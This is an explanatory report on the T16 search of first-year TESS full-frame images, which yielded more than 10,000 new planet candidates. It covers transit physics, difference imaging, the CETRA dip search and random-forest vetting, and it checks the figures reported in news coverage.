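# The T16 search: more than 10,000 candidate planets found in TESS data with machine learning

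## What was announced, and what is a candidate planet?

An exoplanet is a planet that orbits a star other than the Sun. Astronomers found the first one around a Sun-like star in 1995, and by October 2026 they had confirmed 6,445, according to *(More Than) One Thousand TESS Planets!*, a notice from IPAC, the Caltech centre that hosts NASA's official count. Fewer than 100 have been imaged directly, according to NASA, because the glare of their stars hides the rest. Astronomers found about three quarters of the confirmed planets through transits, in which a planet passes between its star and us and the star dims slightly for a few hours.

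A team led from Princeton University found 11,554 candidate planets in the first year of images from NASA's Transiting Exoplanet Survey Satellite (TESS), and reported them in *The T16 Planet Hunt* (Roth, Hartman and colleagues, 2026). The team released the preprint on 20 April 2026 and published the final version in the *Astrophysical Journal Supplement Series* in May. They describe the search as semi-automated. Software looked for dips in the brightness of tens of millions of stars, a random forest (a machine-learning classifier that combines the results of many decision trees) sorted the dips, and at least one person looked at every candidate that made the list.

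Of the 11,554 candidates, 10,091 are new and have more than one transit. Another 411 are new but transited only once while TESS was observing, so nobody knows how long their orbits take. Together these make 10,502 new candidates, though most news stories quote the 10,091. The remaining 1,052 were already on earlier lists of TESS candidates. The candidates with more than one transit take between half a day and 27 days to orbit their stars.

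By publication, the team had followed up only one of the new candidates with another telescope. It turned out to be a real planet, a gas giant called TIC 183374187 b, and its measurements are useful for showing how transits work.

### How a transit reveals a planet

Seen from far away, a star is a bright disc and a transiting planet is a small dark disc in front of it. The share of light that goes missing is roughly the ratio of the two areas:

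depth ≈ (planet's radius ÷ star's radius)²

Jupiter has about a tenth of the Sun's radius, so a distant observer would see it block about 1% of the Sun's light. The Earth has less than a hundredth of the Sun's radius and would block 0.008%. Roth and colleagues measured a radius ratio of 0.0959 for TIC 183374187 b, and squaring that gives a dip of about 0.9%. Squaring the ratio is an approximation because a star's disc is a little darker towards its edge.

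Detecting such a dip depends on the noise. Each half-hourly TESS reading of this star has an uncertainty of about a third of one per cent. The planet transits every 5.06 days, or about five times in the 27 days that TESS watched, and each transit lasts a little over four hours, which is eight or nine readings. A 0.9% dip stands out well in these data. An Earth-sized planet on the same orbit would cause a dip about 70 times smaller than the uncertainty on one reading. Averaging the readings from all five transits would still leave the noise about ten times larger than the dip, which is why a search of faint stars mostly finds giant planets.

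The other limit is geometry. We see a transit only if the orbit happens to lie nearly edge-on to us. Take a circular orbit of radius *a*, tilted at an angle *i*, where 90° means exactly edge-on. At its closest the planet's centre appears to pass *a* cos *i* from the centre of the star, so it crosses the disc only when *a* cos *i* is smaller than the star's radius. If orbits point in random directions, cos *i* is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and so:

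chance of a transit ≈ star's radius ÷ radius of the orbit

TIC 183374187 b orbits at 8.75 times the radius of its star, which gives it an 11% chance of transiting as seen from a random direction. A chance near 10% is typical for a hot Jupiter, a gas giant that orbits very close to its star, usually in less than ten days. An observer at a random place in the Galaxy would have only about a 0.5% chance of seeing the Earth cross the Sun. The chance falls with the orbital period to the power of two thirds, so a planet with a period eight times as long is a quarter as likely to transit.

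About nine in ten hot Jupiters never transit as seen from Earth, so a transit survey has to observe an enormous number of stars. Any list of transiting planets is also heavily biased towards large planets on short orbits, however common other kinds may be.

### TESS and the magnitude scale

TESS launched in April 2018 to observe many stars at once. It has four cameras with lenses about 10 centimetres across, smaller than many amateur telescopes, and together they cover a strip of sky 24 degrees by 96. The satellite observes one strip for two of its orbits, about 27 days, and then moves to the next. Each observing period is called a sector, and the first year, Cycle 1, had 13.

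Roth and colleagues required a candidate to transit more than once. They searched each sector separately, so a planet on a 20-day orbit could transit at most twice in the data they used. Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reported a stricter requirement of at least three transits, and gave this as a reason to think most of the candidates are real. That requirement can't have applied to the whole list, which includes periods of up to 27 days. Three transits span two full orbits, which fit in one sector only if the period is no longer than about two weeks.

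TESS's wide field of view makes its images less sharp. Each pixel covers about 21 arcseconds of sky, so the full Moon would be only about 90 pixels across, and in a crowded field several stars share a pixel. Astronomers call this mixing of light from neighbouring stars a blend, and blends cause much of the trouble described in the rest of this report.

TESS could not send all its data to Earth. During its first two years, it saved readings every two minutes for about 307,000 chosen stars, mostly brighter than magnitude 12. It captured other stars only in full-frame images, which show its whole field of view. In the first year, it made one of these images every half hour by adding up 90 groups of ten two-second exposures. Within each group, it discarded the brightest and faintest value in each pixel to remove cosmic-ray hits and summed the other eight. The images from all sectors contain more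 than 100 million stars down to magnitude 16. Hartman, Bakos and colleagues (2025), in *The T16 Project*, turned the first year of images into light curves, which record each star's brightness over time. The project is named after its limit, T = 16, where T is a star's magnitude in the red and near-infrared light that TESS detects.

Magnitude is a logarithmic scale of brightness, with larger numbers for fainter stars. A star becomes ten times fainter with every increase of 2.5 magnitudes. The faintest stars most people can see without a telescope are around magnitude 6, and a star of magnitude 16 is ten thousand times fainter than those.

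Earlier searches of TESS images mostly stopped well short of that. They kept to brighter stars so that other telescopes could follow up whatever they found, but this left many giant planets unfound. A Jupiter-sized planet blocks the same 1% of the light from a faint star as from a bright one, and a dip that deep is still detectable in the noisier data from a faint star. Going ten times fainter means seeing the same kind of star about three times farther away, in a volume of space about 30 times as large, although the real gain is smaller because the Galaxy's disc is thin and full of dust. Roth and colleagues cite several forecasts, the earliest from 2015, of tens of thousands of detectable planets around faint TESS stars, so a list of ten thousand candidates is plausible.

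### From signal to candidate to planet

TESS teams call a dip in a light curve a "threshold crossing event" if it is strong enough to be worth examining. Many of these events are not caused by planets.

Some candidates are false alarms caused by noise or the instrument. Others are false positives, where something in the sky did dim but a planet wasn't the cause. The usual cause is an eclipsing binary, a pair of stars that take turns hiding each other as seen from Earth. Two stars of similar size produce a dip far too deep for a planet, so they are easy to rule out. It is harder to rule out a blend, where the binary's light mixes with light from other stars in the same pixel. If a faint binary supplies 2% of the light in a pixel and loses half of its own light at each eclipse, the whole pixel dims by 1%, just as it would if a planet the size of Jupiter crossed a star like the Sun.

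Astronomers call checking signals for such problems, by software or by eye, vetting, and a candidate is a signal that has passed it. Candidates vary widely in quality, depending on how carefully they were checked. Roth and colleagues warn that they had too many signals to inspect each one very thoroughly, and that their list may contain more eclipsing binaries than usual.

Confirming a candidate usually takes new observations, often with a different telescope. A transit gives the object's size but not its mass, and a star can be mistaken for a planet on size alone because the smallest stars are about as big as Jupiter. The classic way to confirm a planet is to use small shifts in its star's spectrum to measure the star's radial velocity, its motion towards or away from us. A planet's gravity changes that velocity by metres or tens of metres per second, while a companion star changes it by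 kilometres per second. Astronomers can work out the object's mass from the size of the change. If the mass is planetary and the velocity varies with the same period as the transits, the planet is more or less confirmed.

Astronomers can't measure the masses of many small planets and planets around faint stars, so they use statistical validation instead. They list every other explanation they can think of for the dip in starlight, calculate how probable each one is given the star and its neighbours, and accept the planet if the combined probability is very small. Official counts of confirmed planets include validated planets, even though nobody has measured their masses.

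The TESS project keeps its own list of candidates, the TESS Objects of Interest, or TOIs. Astronomers outside the project can submit candidates as Community TESS Objects of Interest, or CTOIs, and the project promotes some of those to TOIs after reviewing them. When Roth and colleagues compared catalogues in January 2026, there were 7,890 TOIs and 3,926 CTOIs. By 8 September, the NASA Exoplanet Archive listed 8,148 TESS project candidates. The T16 candidates go on the community list, and the new ones with repeated transits would alone increase it from 3,926 to about 14,000.

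An object stays on the TOI list even after astronomers confirm it as a planet or mark it as a false positive. The T16 total of 11,554 candidates includes 1,052 that were already known, made up of 928 TOIs and 124 CTOIs. Other astronomers had already confirmed 169 of those TOIs as planets and marked 76 as false positives, so at least 245 of the candidates had been settled before the paper came out.

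### Checking the headline numbers

The press coverage got the main point right, that these are candidates and most need more work, but it misreported several of the numbers.

The search used 83,717,159 light curves, but two news articles give this as the number of stars. Live Science's *Scientists identify 10,000 'impossible' exoplanet candidates* says the team analysed "precisely 83,717,159 stars", and Universe Today's *The Planet Haul That Changes Everything* gives the same figure. Sectors overlap near the pole of TESS's sky, so a star there can have several light curves from the same year, and the average is about one and a half per star. Hartman and colleagues, who made the light curves, count 56,401,549 stars. Roth and colleagues give 54,401,549, and Eos followed them with "more than 54 million". The 54 is almost certainly a misprint, because the two figures differ in a single digit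 and Hartman and colleagues give theirs in both the abstract and the results, with a rounded 56 million in a table.

(Live Science also gives 10,052 new candidates, which looks like 10,502 with two digits swapped.)

Gohd (2026), in *Scientists found 10,000 possible exoplanets hiding in NASA data*, wrote that the survey looked at stars 16 times fainter than the ones TESS typically targets. Universe Today gives the same factor, and Eos says "up to" 16 times. The factor depends on the starting point, and it is hard to get 16 from the obvious ones. The main earlier search of the full-frame images, which used light curves from MIT's Quick-Look Pipeline, went down to magnitude 13.5. Going from there to magnitude 16 is a difference of 2.5 magnitudes, or a factor of ten in brightness. From magnitude 12, roughly the limit for the stars that TESS recorded every two minutes, the factor is about 40.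 A factor of 16 would need a starting point of magnitude 13. My guess is that someone mistook the "16" in "magnitude 16" for a ratio, but a correction shouldn't rest on that guess. Live Science wrote "up to 16 magnitudes dimmer than the normal threshold", which would be a factor of 2.5 million.

Roth and colleagues write in their abstract that the new list more than doubles the number of known TESS candidates, and in their conclusions they give a factor of 2.4. Adding the 10,502 new candidates to the 7,890 TOIs multiplies the total by 2.3. They may have got 2.4 by adding all 11,143 candidates with repeated transits, including those already known. These calculations leave out the CTOIs, the known candidates on the community list. If no object were on both lists, they would have 11,816 entries between them, and the T16 search would multiply that by only 1.9. The lists do overlap, and the total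 at least doubles if 1,314 or more of the 3,926 CTOIs, about a third, are also TOIs.

The increase looks larger when compared with NASA's sky map of the confirmed and candidate planets that TESS had identified by September 2025. That map had nearly 6,000 dots, presumably because it left out the known false positives, and the new list multiplies that total by more than 2.7. "Roughly doubles" is a safe description by either count, and that is a large increase for a search that used about 15% of the available TESS data.

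Live Science reported that the list could almost triple the number of known exoplanets, to nearly 18,000, if astronomers confirm every candidate. Adding the list's 11,554 entries to October's total of 6,445 gives 17,999, or 2.8 times as many as before. But this counts 169 confirmed planets twice, because they were already in the total, and includes 76 entries that others had already marked as false positives. Adding only the 10,502 new candidates gives 16,947, or 2.6 times as many. Tripling the total would take 12,890 additional planets, more than the list contains.

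The double counting matters much less than the assumption that every candidate is real, which no survey of this kind has a record to support. Eos was more careful and wrote that the list "could more than double" the number of confirmed planets. For that to happen, about 61% of the new candidates would have to be real and then be confirmed, one star at a time. Confirmation is slow. The official count reached 6,000 in September 2025, when more than 8,000 candidates from all missions were awaiting confirmation, according to IPAC's *The NASA Exoplanet Archive Hits 6,000 Planets*. On 12 November 2026 it stood at 6,470, according to a Moroccan news report, Akhbarona's *ناسا تضيف ستة كواكب إلى أرشيفها بينها عملاقان يدوران حول نجم واحد* (2026). All telescopes and methods combined had added 470 planets in about fourteen months.

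## How were the images turned into light curves and searched for dips?

### Why earlier searches stopped at brighter stars

Before the T16 project made its light curves, two other projects had released their own for stars as faint as magnitude 16, using the same year of images. Hartman and colleagues list these as TGLC, the TESS-Gaia Light Curve project, and eleanor-lite, from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Hardly anyone had searched the faint stars' light curves for planets, mainly because of the work involved. Limited computing power was another reason, and *Two Validated Planets and 179 Candidates* (Lastovka, Barclay and colleagues, 2026) reports that it set the magnitude-13.5 cutoff of MIT's Quick-Look Pipeline.

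By 2021, software could already find dips around faint stars, but it found far more than people had time to sort. During TESS's first two years, the MIT team inspected signals by hand only for stars brighter than magnitude 10.5. *The TESS Faint Star Search* (Kunimoto, Daylan and colleagues, 2021) extended this to magnitude 13.5. Software had flagged 2,507,460 signals, and a neural network reduced them to 686,242, still far too many to inspect by eye. Kunimoto and colleagues wrote further automatic tests that left 6,936, inspected those by eye, and added 1,617 candidates to the official list.

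TESS's large pixels also affect faint stars most. Astronomers usually make a light curve by adding up the light inside a small circle, called an aperture, around the star in each image. In a TESS image, the circle often contains other stars. Bouma, Hartman and colleagues (2019), in *Cluster Difference Imaging Photometric Survey. I*, calculated how much of the light in a circle two pixels in radius comes from the intended star, for members of star clusters down to magnitude 16. The median was 13%. At that level, a 1% dip shrinks to 0.13%, which makes a planet the size of Jupiter look the size of Neptune.

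Crowding is a serious problem for clusters because most of them lie near the plane of the Galaxy, as do a large share of all stars. Bouma and colleagues found that a single TESS detector, which has only 4.2 million pixels, can capture millions of stars down to about magnitude 16 when pointed at the plane. Because of this crowding, the TESS team gave low priority in the first year to two-minute targets within 15 degrees of the plane.

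### Subtracting the stars that don't change

The T16 team dealt with crowding by difference imaging, which measures only what has changed between one image and another. They didn't have to start from scratch. Bouma and colleagues had already subtracted the images for a survey of young stars and clusters, and Hartman and colleagues reused their subtracted images to measure every star down to magnitude 16. The software handles each of TESS's 16 detectors separately in each sector, which makes 208 sets of images for the year. For each set it does the following:

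1. It removes the background. Light from the Earth and Moon scatters into the cameras and changes as TESS moves around its orbit. The software estimates this glow from the median brightness in a box 48 pixels wide around each pixel, smooths the estimate and subtracts it.
2. It lines the images up. TESS points steadily, so this usually moves the stars by less than a pixel. The team threw out frames taken while the spacecraft was resetting its reaction wheels, which smears the stars.
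3. It builds a reference image from about 50 frames with little background light, by matching their sharpness and taking the median at each pixel. The result has much less noise than any single frame.
4. It blurs the reference to match each exposure. Stars change shape slightly from one image to the next as the spacecraft jitters and its temperature changes, and without this step every bright star would leave a ring behind.
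5. It subtracts the blurred reference from the exposure.

In symbols, if *I* is the exposure and *R* the reference, the difference image is

D = I − (R ⊗ K)

where *K* is a 7-by-7 grid of weights and ⊗ means that each pixel of the reference is spread over its neighbours according to those weights. The software chooses the weights that make the squared differences as small as possible around bright, isolated stars. A star of constant brightness then vanishes from *D*, apart from noise, and a star that has dimmed leaves a dark spot.

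Hartman and colleagues measured the light in *D* inside three circles around each star, with radii of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.25 pixels. The smallest circle works best for faint stars because it includes less background light, and the largest works best for bright ones. They centred the circles on positions from Gaia, the European Space Agency's star-mapping satellite.

This gives the amount of missing light, but a transit depth is a fraction of the star's normal brightness, so that brightness is needed too. The team calculated it from Gaia's catalogue because measuring it on the TESS reference image would have reintroduced light from neighbouring stars. Gaia can separate stars about one arcsecond apart, compared with about 20 for TESS. The conversion from Gaia's magnitudes is accurate to about 0.1 magnitude, so an individual star's dips can appear about 10% too deep or too shallow. This error scales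 the signal and the noise equally, so it doesn't make a dip harder to detect.

Difference imaging corrects for neighbours that shine steadily. If a star supplies 13% of the light in its circle and dims by 1%, the total light falls by only 0.13%, but the software divides the missing light by the star's own brightness and recovers the 1% dip. The neighbours still add random noise, so a star in a crowd has a noisier light curve than the same star alone.

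The software can't correct for a neighbour that varies. When the neighbour dims, the circle around the target collects less light, and the software divides that loss by the target's brightness instead of the neighbour's. Suppose a neighbour is ten times brighter than the target and dims by 0.1%. If all its light falls inside the circle, the target appears to dim by 1%. Hartman and colleagues warn that the false signal can be enormous when a faint star is beside a bright variable one, and that the calculated brightness can even be negative. One eclipsing binary can put copies of its eclipses into the light curves of the stars around it, and the team had to remove these copies later.

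Lastovka and colleagues instead made their light curves by fitting a model of how TESS spreads starlight across its pixels, for both the target and the catalogued stars around it. But their model also assumes that the neighbours' relative brightness stays constant, so the two methods have the same weakness.

### Removing the instrument's own signals

The raw light curves contain much variation that comes from TESS itself. For stars around magnitude 8, Hartman and colleagues found scatter more than 100 times larger than theory predicts. The faintest stars away from the Galaxy's plane were already close to the theoretical limit, because their random noise is large enough to hide everything else.

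The team cleaned each light curve twice. They first fitted a spline, a smooth curve built from short pieces, with joints one day apart. The fit also included straight-line terms for the star's horizontal and vertical position on the detector and for the detector's temperature. Subtracting this fit removed nearly everything that takes longer than about a day, including slow changes in the stars themselves, but mostly preserved the transits of hot Jupiters, which last a few hours. When Hartman and colleagues checked this on Cepheids, a type of pulsating star, some with periods longer than a day lost 99% of their variation. The team kept the uncleaned light curves for anyone who wants to study such stars.

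They then applied the Trend Filtering Algorithm, which Kovács, Bakos and Noyes (2005) described in *A Trend Filtering Algorithm for wide field variability surveys*. It relies on the fact that a fault in the instrument shows up in many stars at once, while a planet transits only its own star. For each detector and sector the team used 200 template stars that had no obvious variability of their own, spread across the detector and across the range of brightness. The software then tries to reproduce each light curve as a weighted sum of the 200 templates. It picks the weights *c* that minimise

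Σᵢ [ Y(i) − A − Σⱼ cⱼ Xⱼ(i) ]²

where *Y(i)* is the star's brightness in image *i*, *A* is its average brightness, and *Xⱼ(i)* is the brightness of template *j* in the same image. Whatever the templates can reproduce, it subtracts.

A sector gives little more than a thousand readings per star, so a fit with 200 adjustable weights can follow part of a real dip and remove it. *Image Subtraction Reduction of Open Clusters M35 & NGC 2158* (2017), which applied the algorithm to data from NASA's earlier Kepler telescope, warns that it suppresses and distorts real variation when used this way. The same paper found that it helps most with weak signals buried under instrumental drift and makes almost no difference where random noise dominates. Random noise dominates for many of the T16 stars. Fitting the transit and the templates together can avoid the distortion, but only once the transit has been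 found.

Hartman and colleagues used known TESS candidates to measure how much the cleaning reduced transit depths. Transits in the cleaned light curves typically had 91% of their listed depth. Some of the loss may come from fitting the transits with a flat-bottomed box, since a real transit has sloping sides and a rounded floor. Depth is proportional to the square of the radius, so losing 9% of the depth makes a planet look only about 5% too small, which matters little for telling a giant planet from a star. Roth and colleagues cite this result as a reduction of about 10% in the planet's radius, which looks like a slip.

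For 79 known candidates, about 2.5% of the sample, the dip in the T16 light curve was less than a tenth as deep as listed. Hartman and colleagues found no single explanation. A quarter of these objects were false positives or likely eclipsing binaries, compared with 15% of known candidates in general, so some of the 79 were probably not planets.

The spline's one-day spacing is a compromise too. A filter that follows only slow changes leaves starspots and other variability in the data, but one that follows fast changes starts to remove the transits. In *Detecting transiting exoplanets in simulated PLATO data*, Talens, Smith and colleagues (2026) studied the same choice for PLATO, a European planet-hunting telescope due for launch in early 2027. When they cleaned each light curve with four different settings and searched every version, the search software that the T16 team also used recovered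 61.3% of the simulated planets, as many as a far slower method that models the star and the transit together. Those were small planets in two years of data, so the figure doesn't measure T16's success rate. But it suggests that using a single setting for 84 million light curves loses some planets, particularly those with long transits.

### How good are the light curves?

Hartman and colleagues compared their cleaned light curves with those of four other projects, including TESS-SPOC, from NASA's Ames Research Center, which covers up to 160,000 selected stars per sector. They first compared the scatter in the light curves, then the signal-to-pink-noise of known candidates, which is the strength of a dip relative to noise that includes both random scatter and slow, correlated variations.

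| Compared with | Light curves where T16 has less scatter | Known candidates where T16 has the stronger signal |
|---|---|---|
| TESS-SPOC | 69.8% | 44.9% |
| Quick-Look Pipeline | 78.0% | 62.8% |
| TGLC | 77.3% or 85.6%, depending on the TGLC version | 76.6% |
| eleanor-lite | 43.1% | 85.5% |

The two columns give different rankings because heavy cleaning can flatten the dips along with the noise. T16 usually has less scatter than TESS-SPOC but slightly weaker transits. Compared with eleanor-lite, it usually has more scatter but stronger transits. The right-hand column is the better guide for finding planets, and T16 does better on it than all the others except TESS-SPOC.

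I would still be careful with that column. It includes only planets and candidates that people had already found, mostly around fairly bright stars, and light curves from the Quick-Look Pipeline alone led to nearly 70% of them. That gives the older pipelines an advantage. We also can't learn much from the test about stars fainter than magnitude 13.5, which are the reason for the project and which TESS-SPOC and the Quick-Look Pipeline mostly don't cover.

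Quality also varies between detectors. In three of the 208 sets of images, even bright stars have unusually noisy light curves. The worst set comes from one detector in sector 8, where the light curves drop and stay low for up to three days, possibly because light from the bright star Beta Doradus spilled across the chip. Faults like this can produce false alarms in many stars at once.

### Folding a light curve to find a period

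A single transit of a faint star can be impossible to pick out by eye, but if the planet transits several times, the dips can be added together. To do this, the software cuts the light curve into pieces one orbital period long and lays them on top of each other, which astronomers call folding. The dips line up only if the period is right, and because the period isn't known in advance, the software has to try thousands.

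The classic method is Box Least Squares, from Kovács, Zucker and Mazeh (2002), in *A box-fitting algorithm in the search for periodic transits*. At each trial period it folds the light curve and fits the simplest possible transit, a box with one brightness level outside and a lower one inside. It tries boxes of different widths at every position. Let *r* be the fraction of the data inside the box, and *s* the weighted sum of the readings inside it, measured from the star's average. The best-fitting lower level is then *s*/*r*, and the box reduces the squared error of the fit by

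s² ÷ [ r (1 − r) ]

The software keeps the best box at each period and then looks for the period with the greatest improvement. It also finds peaks at simple multiples and fractions of the true period, because some of the dips still line up there.

Hartman and colleagues used this method to test their light curves, trying 100,000 periods for each star. Searching one sector at a time, they recovered 2,639 of 2,971 known TESS candidates, or 89%. The test was lenient because it accepted any of the five strongest peaks and counted multiples of the right period. For the planet search, Roth and colleagues used different software and required a period within 1% of the listed one. They recovered 2,095 of the 3,549 official candidates with first-year light curves, or 59%. Some of the difference was unavoidable, because the second list was longer and included candidates that other astronomers found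 only with later data.

### What CETRA changed

The T16 search looked for dips with the Cambridge Exoplanet Transit Recovery Algorithm (CETRA), which Smith, Ahmed and colleagues presented in *CETRA* (2025). The Box Least Squares method reorders the readings and fits them again for every trial period. CETRA avoids most of that work by looking for single dips before it looks for periods.

It goes through the light curve in time order and tries every possible transit time and duration. At each one it fits a curve with the rounded shape of a real transit. It stores the best depth, the uncertainty on that depth, and a score for how much better the dip fits than a flat line. Then it tries the periods. For each one it picks out the stored dips that are one period apart and finds the single depth that suits them all. It adds up their scores, with a penalty for dips that disagree about the depth:

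total score = Σᵢ [ scoreᵢ − (Δᵢ − Z)² ÷ 2σᵢ² ]

Here *Δᵢ* is the depth of dip *i* fitted on its own, *σᵢ* is its uncertainty, and *Z* is the shared depth. A real planet should block the same amount of light in every transit, so its penalties are small. A glitch that lines up with two real dips usually has a different depth, so it lowers the total.

These fits are independent, so a graphics processor can do thousands of them at once. Smith and colleagues timed CETRA on the light curve of a nearby star with three suspected planets. It took 2.6 seconds on one graphics processor, while Transit Least Squares, a refinement of Box Least Squares that uses a realistic transit shape, took about four minutes on six ordinary processor cores. CETRA's advantage is smaller for sparse data, and T16's light curves have a reading every half hour, compared with every 20 seconds in that test.

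CETRA is also more sensitive, but this probably mattered less. In 20,000 simulated light curves at the highest of three noise levels, it found the right period 3,290 times, compared with 2,713 for Transit Least Squares, a gain of 21%. At the lowest noise level the gain was 0.5%. The simulations covered 173 days, and much of the improvement came from planets with periods too long to detect in a 27-day light curve. Roth and colleagues call CETRA only slightly more accurate and give speed as the main reason to use it.

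The whole search took about six months, or about five light curves per second. Smith and colleagues' timings suggest that a single high-end graphics processor would have needed about two and a half years with CETRA's standard settings, so the team presumably used several or searched more coarsely. Roth and colleagues estimate that modern servers could be about 50 times faster than their hardware, which would shorten the search to about four days.

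After CETRA had found a period, the team ran Box Least Squares at that period and at half, twice and three times its length to help identify eclipsing binaries. Two orbiting stars eclipse each other twice per orbit, and if the eclipses are similar, the search can report them as a single planet with half the true period. At twice the reported period, the two eclipses separate and the box can fit only one of them. For a planet, this halves the number of useful readings, so the signal-to-noise falls by a factor of √2, or about 30%. If one eclipse is twice as deep as the other, the box fits the deeper one and the signal-to-noise falls by only 6%. The team passed the statistics from these fits to the random forest classifier. All the earlier steps, including making the light curves, cleaning them and searching for dips, used conventional statistics without machine learning.

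### A hot Jupiter at two magnitudes

How faint can a star be before a typical hot Jupiter disappears into the noise? Take a planet that blocks 1% of its star's light for three hours, every 3.5 days. In 27 days it transits seven or eight times. Each transit covers six half-hourly readings, so on average about 46 readings fall inside a transit. Kovács and colleagues give the signal-to-noise as

signal-to-noise = (δ ÷ σ) × √(nq)

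where *δ* is the depth, *σ* is the noise on one reading, *n* is the number of readings and *q* is the fraction of them in transit, so *nq* is 46.

I use TIC 183374187 again as the brighter star, with a magnitude of 14.1 and noise of 0.33% per reading. I set the fainter star at the project's limit of magnitude 16, where Hartman and colleagues expect TESS to reach a precision of about 1% in one hour. A half-hour reading has √2 times as much noise, or about 1.4%.

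| | Magnitude 14.1 | Magnitude 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on one reading | 0.33% | 1.4% |
| Signal-to-noise, one transit | 7.5 | 1.7 |
| Signal-to-noise, all transits | 21 | 4.8 |
| Depth needed to reach 10 | 0.48% | 2.1% |

Kovács and colleagues found that a detection becomes likely above a signal-to-noise ratio of about 6. Roth and colleagues removed everything with a signal-to-pink-noise ratio below 10. The planet easily passes both limits at magnitude 14.1 and fails both at magnitude 16. Interpolating between the two stars, the ratio for a 1% dip falls below 10 at about magnitude 15. These figures are optimistic because the formula assumes purely random noise and ignores the depth lost in cleaning.

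The search goes down to magnitude 16, but it is less sensitive for fainter stars. Near the limit, a planet has to block more than 2% of its star's light to be detected. A Jupiter-sized planet blocks that much only if the star's radius is less than about 0.7 times the Sun's. Eclipsing binaries produce such deep dips much more easily, which is one reason to be more suspicious of the faintest candidates.

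### Why the search favours short orbits

In a single sector, a planet on a longer orbit transits fewer times. Each transit lasts somewhat longer, which makes up for part of the loss, so the signal-to-noise ratio is inversely proportional to the cube root of the period. A planet with a 13.5-day period has a ratio about a third lower than the same planet at 3.5 days.

Periods longer than 13.5 days, half the length of a sector, are a worse problem because the planet may transit only once, and then its period can't be measured. For a period *P* between 13.5 and 27 days, the chance of seeing two transits is (27 − *P*) ÷ *P*, ignoring gaps in the data. At 20 days that is 35%. A planet with a 20-day period is also less than a third as likely as one with a 3.5-day period to cross its star from our point of view. Together, these effects make TESS about a ninth as likely to see it transit twice, before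 allowing for the weaker signal. Kunimoto and colleagues faced the same limit in their search of mostly single-sector data.

Joining sectors would help for stars that TESS observed more than once. It would also help with faint stars. At magnitude 16, four or five sectors would raise the 1% dip's signal-to-noise to 10. But computing time grows faster than the amount of data. In Smith and colleagues' tests, CETRA's period search took 0.94 seconds on a 30-day light curve and 178 seconds on a 720-day one, about 190 times as long for 24 times as much data. Roth and colleagues left a search of the combined sectors for later.

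## What did the machine learning do?

CETRA reports a best period for every light curve, including the great majority that contain no transit. In those, it has only found the noise that looks most like a transit. The search therefore produced 83.7 million possible signals. Looking at each one for ten seconds, day and night, would take a person more than 26 years.

Roth and colleagues used random forests for the first round of sorting. For each light curve, a forest takes measurements of the dip and the star and returns the probabilities that the light curve contains no signal, an eclipsing binary or a transiting planet. The team kept a light curve if the probability of a transiting planet was at least 0.5.

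### From one decision tree to a forest

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about measurements, like a flow chart. A person could write the questions, but in machine learning the software chooses them, using examples that already have labels. Here are six invented examples, with three measurements of the kind the team used:

| Light curve | Signal-to-pink-noise | Fall in signal when the period is doubled | Depth | Label |
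|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 35% | 0.4% | No signal |
| B | 7 | 10% | 0.9% | No signal |
| C | 14 | 6% | 1.0% | Eclipsing binary |
| D | 30 | 15% | 4.0% | Eclipsing binary |
| E | 12 | 31% | 1.1% | Transit |
| F | 21 | 29% | 0.8% | Transit |

As explained earlier, doubling the period weakens a planet's signal by about 30%, and a binary's by less if its eclipses are unequal.

To choose the first question, the software tries every measurement with every possible cut-off and picks the question that leaves the two resulting groups least mixed. A common measure of mixing is the Gini impurity:

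G = 1 − Σₖ pₖ²

Here *pₖ* is the fraction of the group that belongs to class *k*. *G* is the chance that two random draws from the group, with the first one put back, belong to different classes. The six examples start with *G* = 0.67. Dividing them by whether the signal-to-pink-noise is above 9.5 puts A and B in one group, where *G* is 0, and the other four in a second group, where *G* is 0.5. The average, weighted by group size, is 0.33. No question about either of the other measurements brings the average below 0.44, so the software's first question is about signal-to-pink-noise.

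Four examples are still mixed. Checking whether the signal falls by more than 22% when the period is doubled separates the binaries from the planets perfectly. This completes the tree, which never uses the depth.

A single tree like this can easily misclassify a signal. Some binaries have a second eclipse too shallow to see, so doubling the period weakens their signal by 30%, just as it would for a planet. If such a binary has a signal-to-pink-noise ratio of 25 and a depth of 4.5%, the tree labels it a transit.

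In *Random Forests*, Breiman (2001) described a way around this by growing many trees and making them differ. Each tree gets its own random sample of the examples, drawn with replacement, so some examples appear more than once and about a third don't appear at all. At each question, the software can choose from only a few randomly picked measurements. Suppose one tree's sample contains D twice and leaves out C, and depth is the only measurement available. The question then becomes whether the depth is more than about 2.5%, and this tree labels the troublesome binary correctly.

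Each tree's label counts as one vote. If 60 of 100 trees label the light curve a binary and 40 label it a transit, the forest gives it a 0.6 probability of being a binary and a 0.4 probability of being a transit.

Voting helps because the trees make different mistakes. Breiman proved an upper limit on a forest's error rate:

error rate ≤ ρ (1 − s²) ÷ s²

The strength *s* is the right class's average lead over its closest rival, as a share of the votes. The correlation *ρ* measures how much the trees tend to make mistakes on the same examples. The limit is loose, but it explains why the method uses randomness. If the trees stay equally strong, halving their correlation halves the limit. Breiman also proved that the error rate approaches a fixed value as the number of trees grows, so adding trees does no harm.

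A forest can be much more accurate than its individual trees. In Breiman's test on recognising letters of the alphabet, the individual trees were wrong 19.8% of the time and the forest 3.5%. On a set of German credit records, where the measurements were less informative, the error rate fell only from 33% to 24%.

### Why a forest, and is it AI?

Roth and colleagues considered neural networks, which many planet searches use, but chose random forests, partly because they take little computation to run on tens of millions of light curves. Random forests can also be quick to train. Breiman trained one with 100 trees on images of zip-code digits in four minutes on a 250 MHz Macintosh.

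Random forests also cope well with noisy and incomplete data, which matters because Gaia doesn't provide a temperature and luminosity for every star. They can handle measurements on very different scales too, such as a transit depth of 0.01 and a star's temperature of 5,800. These would be awkward for a method that calculates how far apart two examples are, which random forests never do. *AutoRegressive Planet Search* (2019) gives this as a reason why random forests suit astronomy.

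The team could also see which measurements a forest relies on most. One common way is to add up, across all the trees, how much the questions about each measurement reduce the mixing of classes. A comparable ranking is harder to get from a neural network.

The drawback of a random forest is that it uses only the measurements people give it. A neural network can use the folded light curve itself, including details of its shape that nobody thought to measure.

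Machine learning is a branch of artificial intelligence, so the search can correctly be called a use of AI. Universities and news outlets often describe similar work this way. For example, the University of Warwick's *AI approach uncovers dozens of hidden planets* uses the term for RAVEN, another machine-learning pipeline for TESS data. But many readers now take "AI" to mean a language model such as ChatGPT, and a random forest is very different. It turns 30 numbers into three probabilities, and it can't read a paper or discuss why a signal looks odd. The method was already 25 years old when the T16 list came out.

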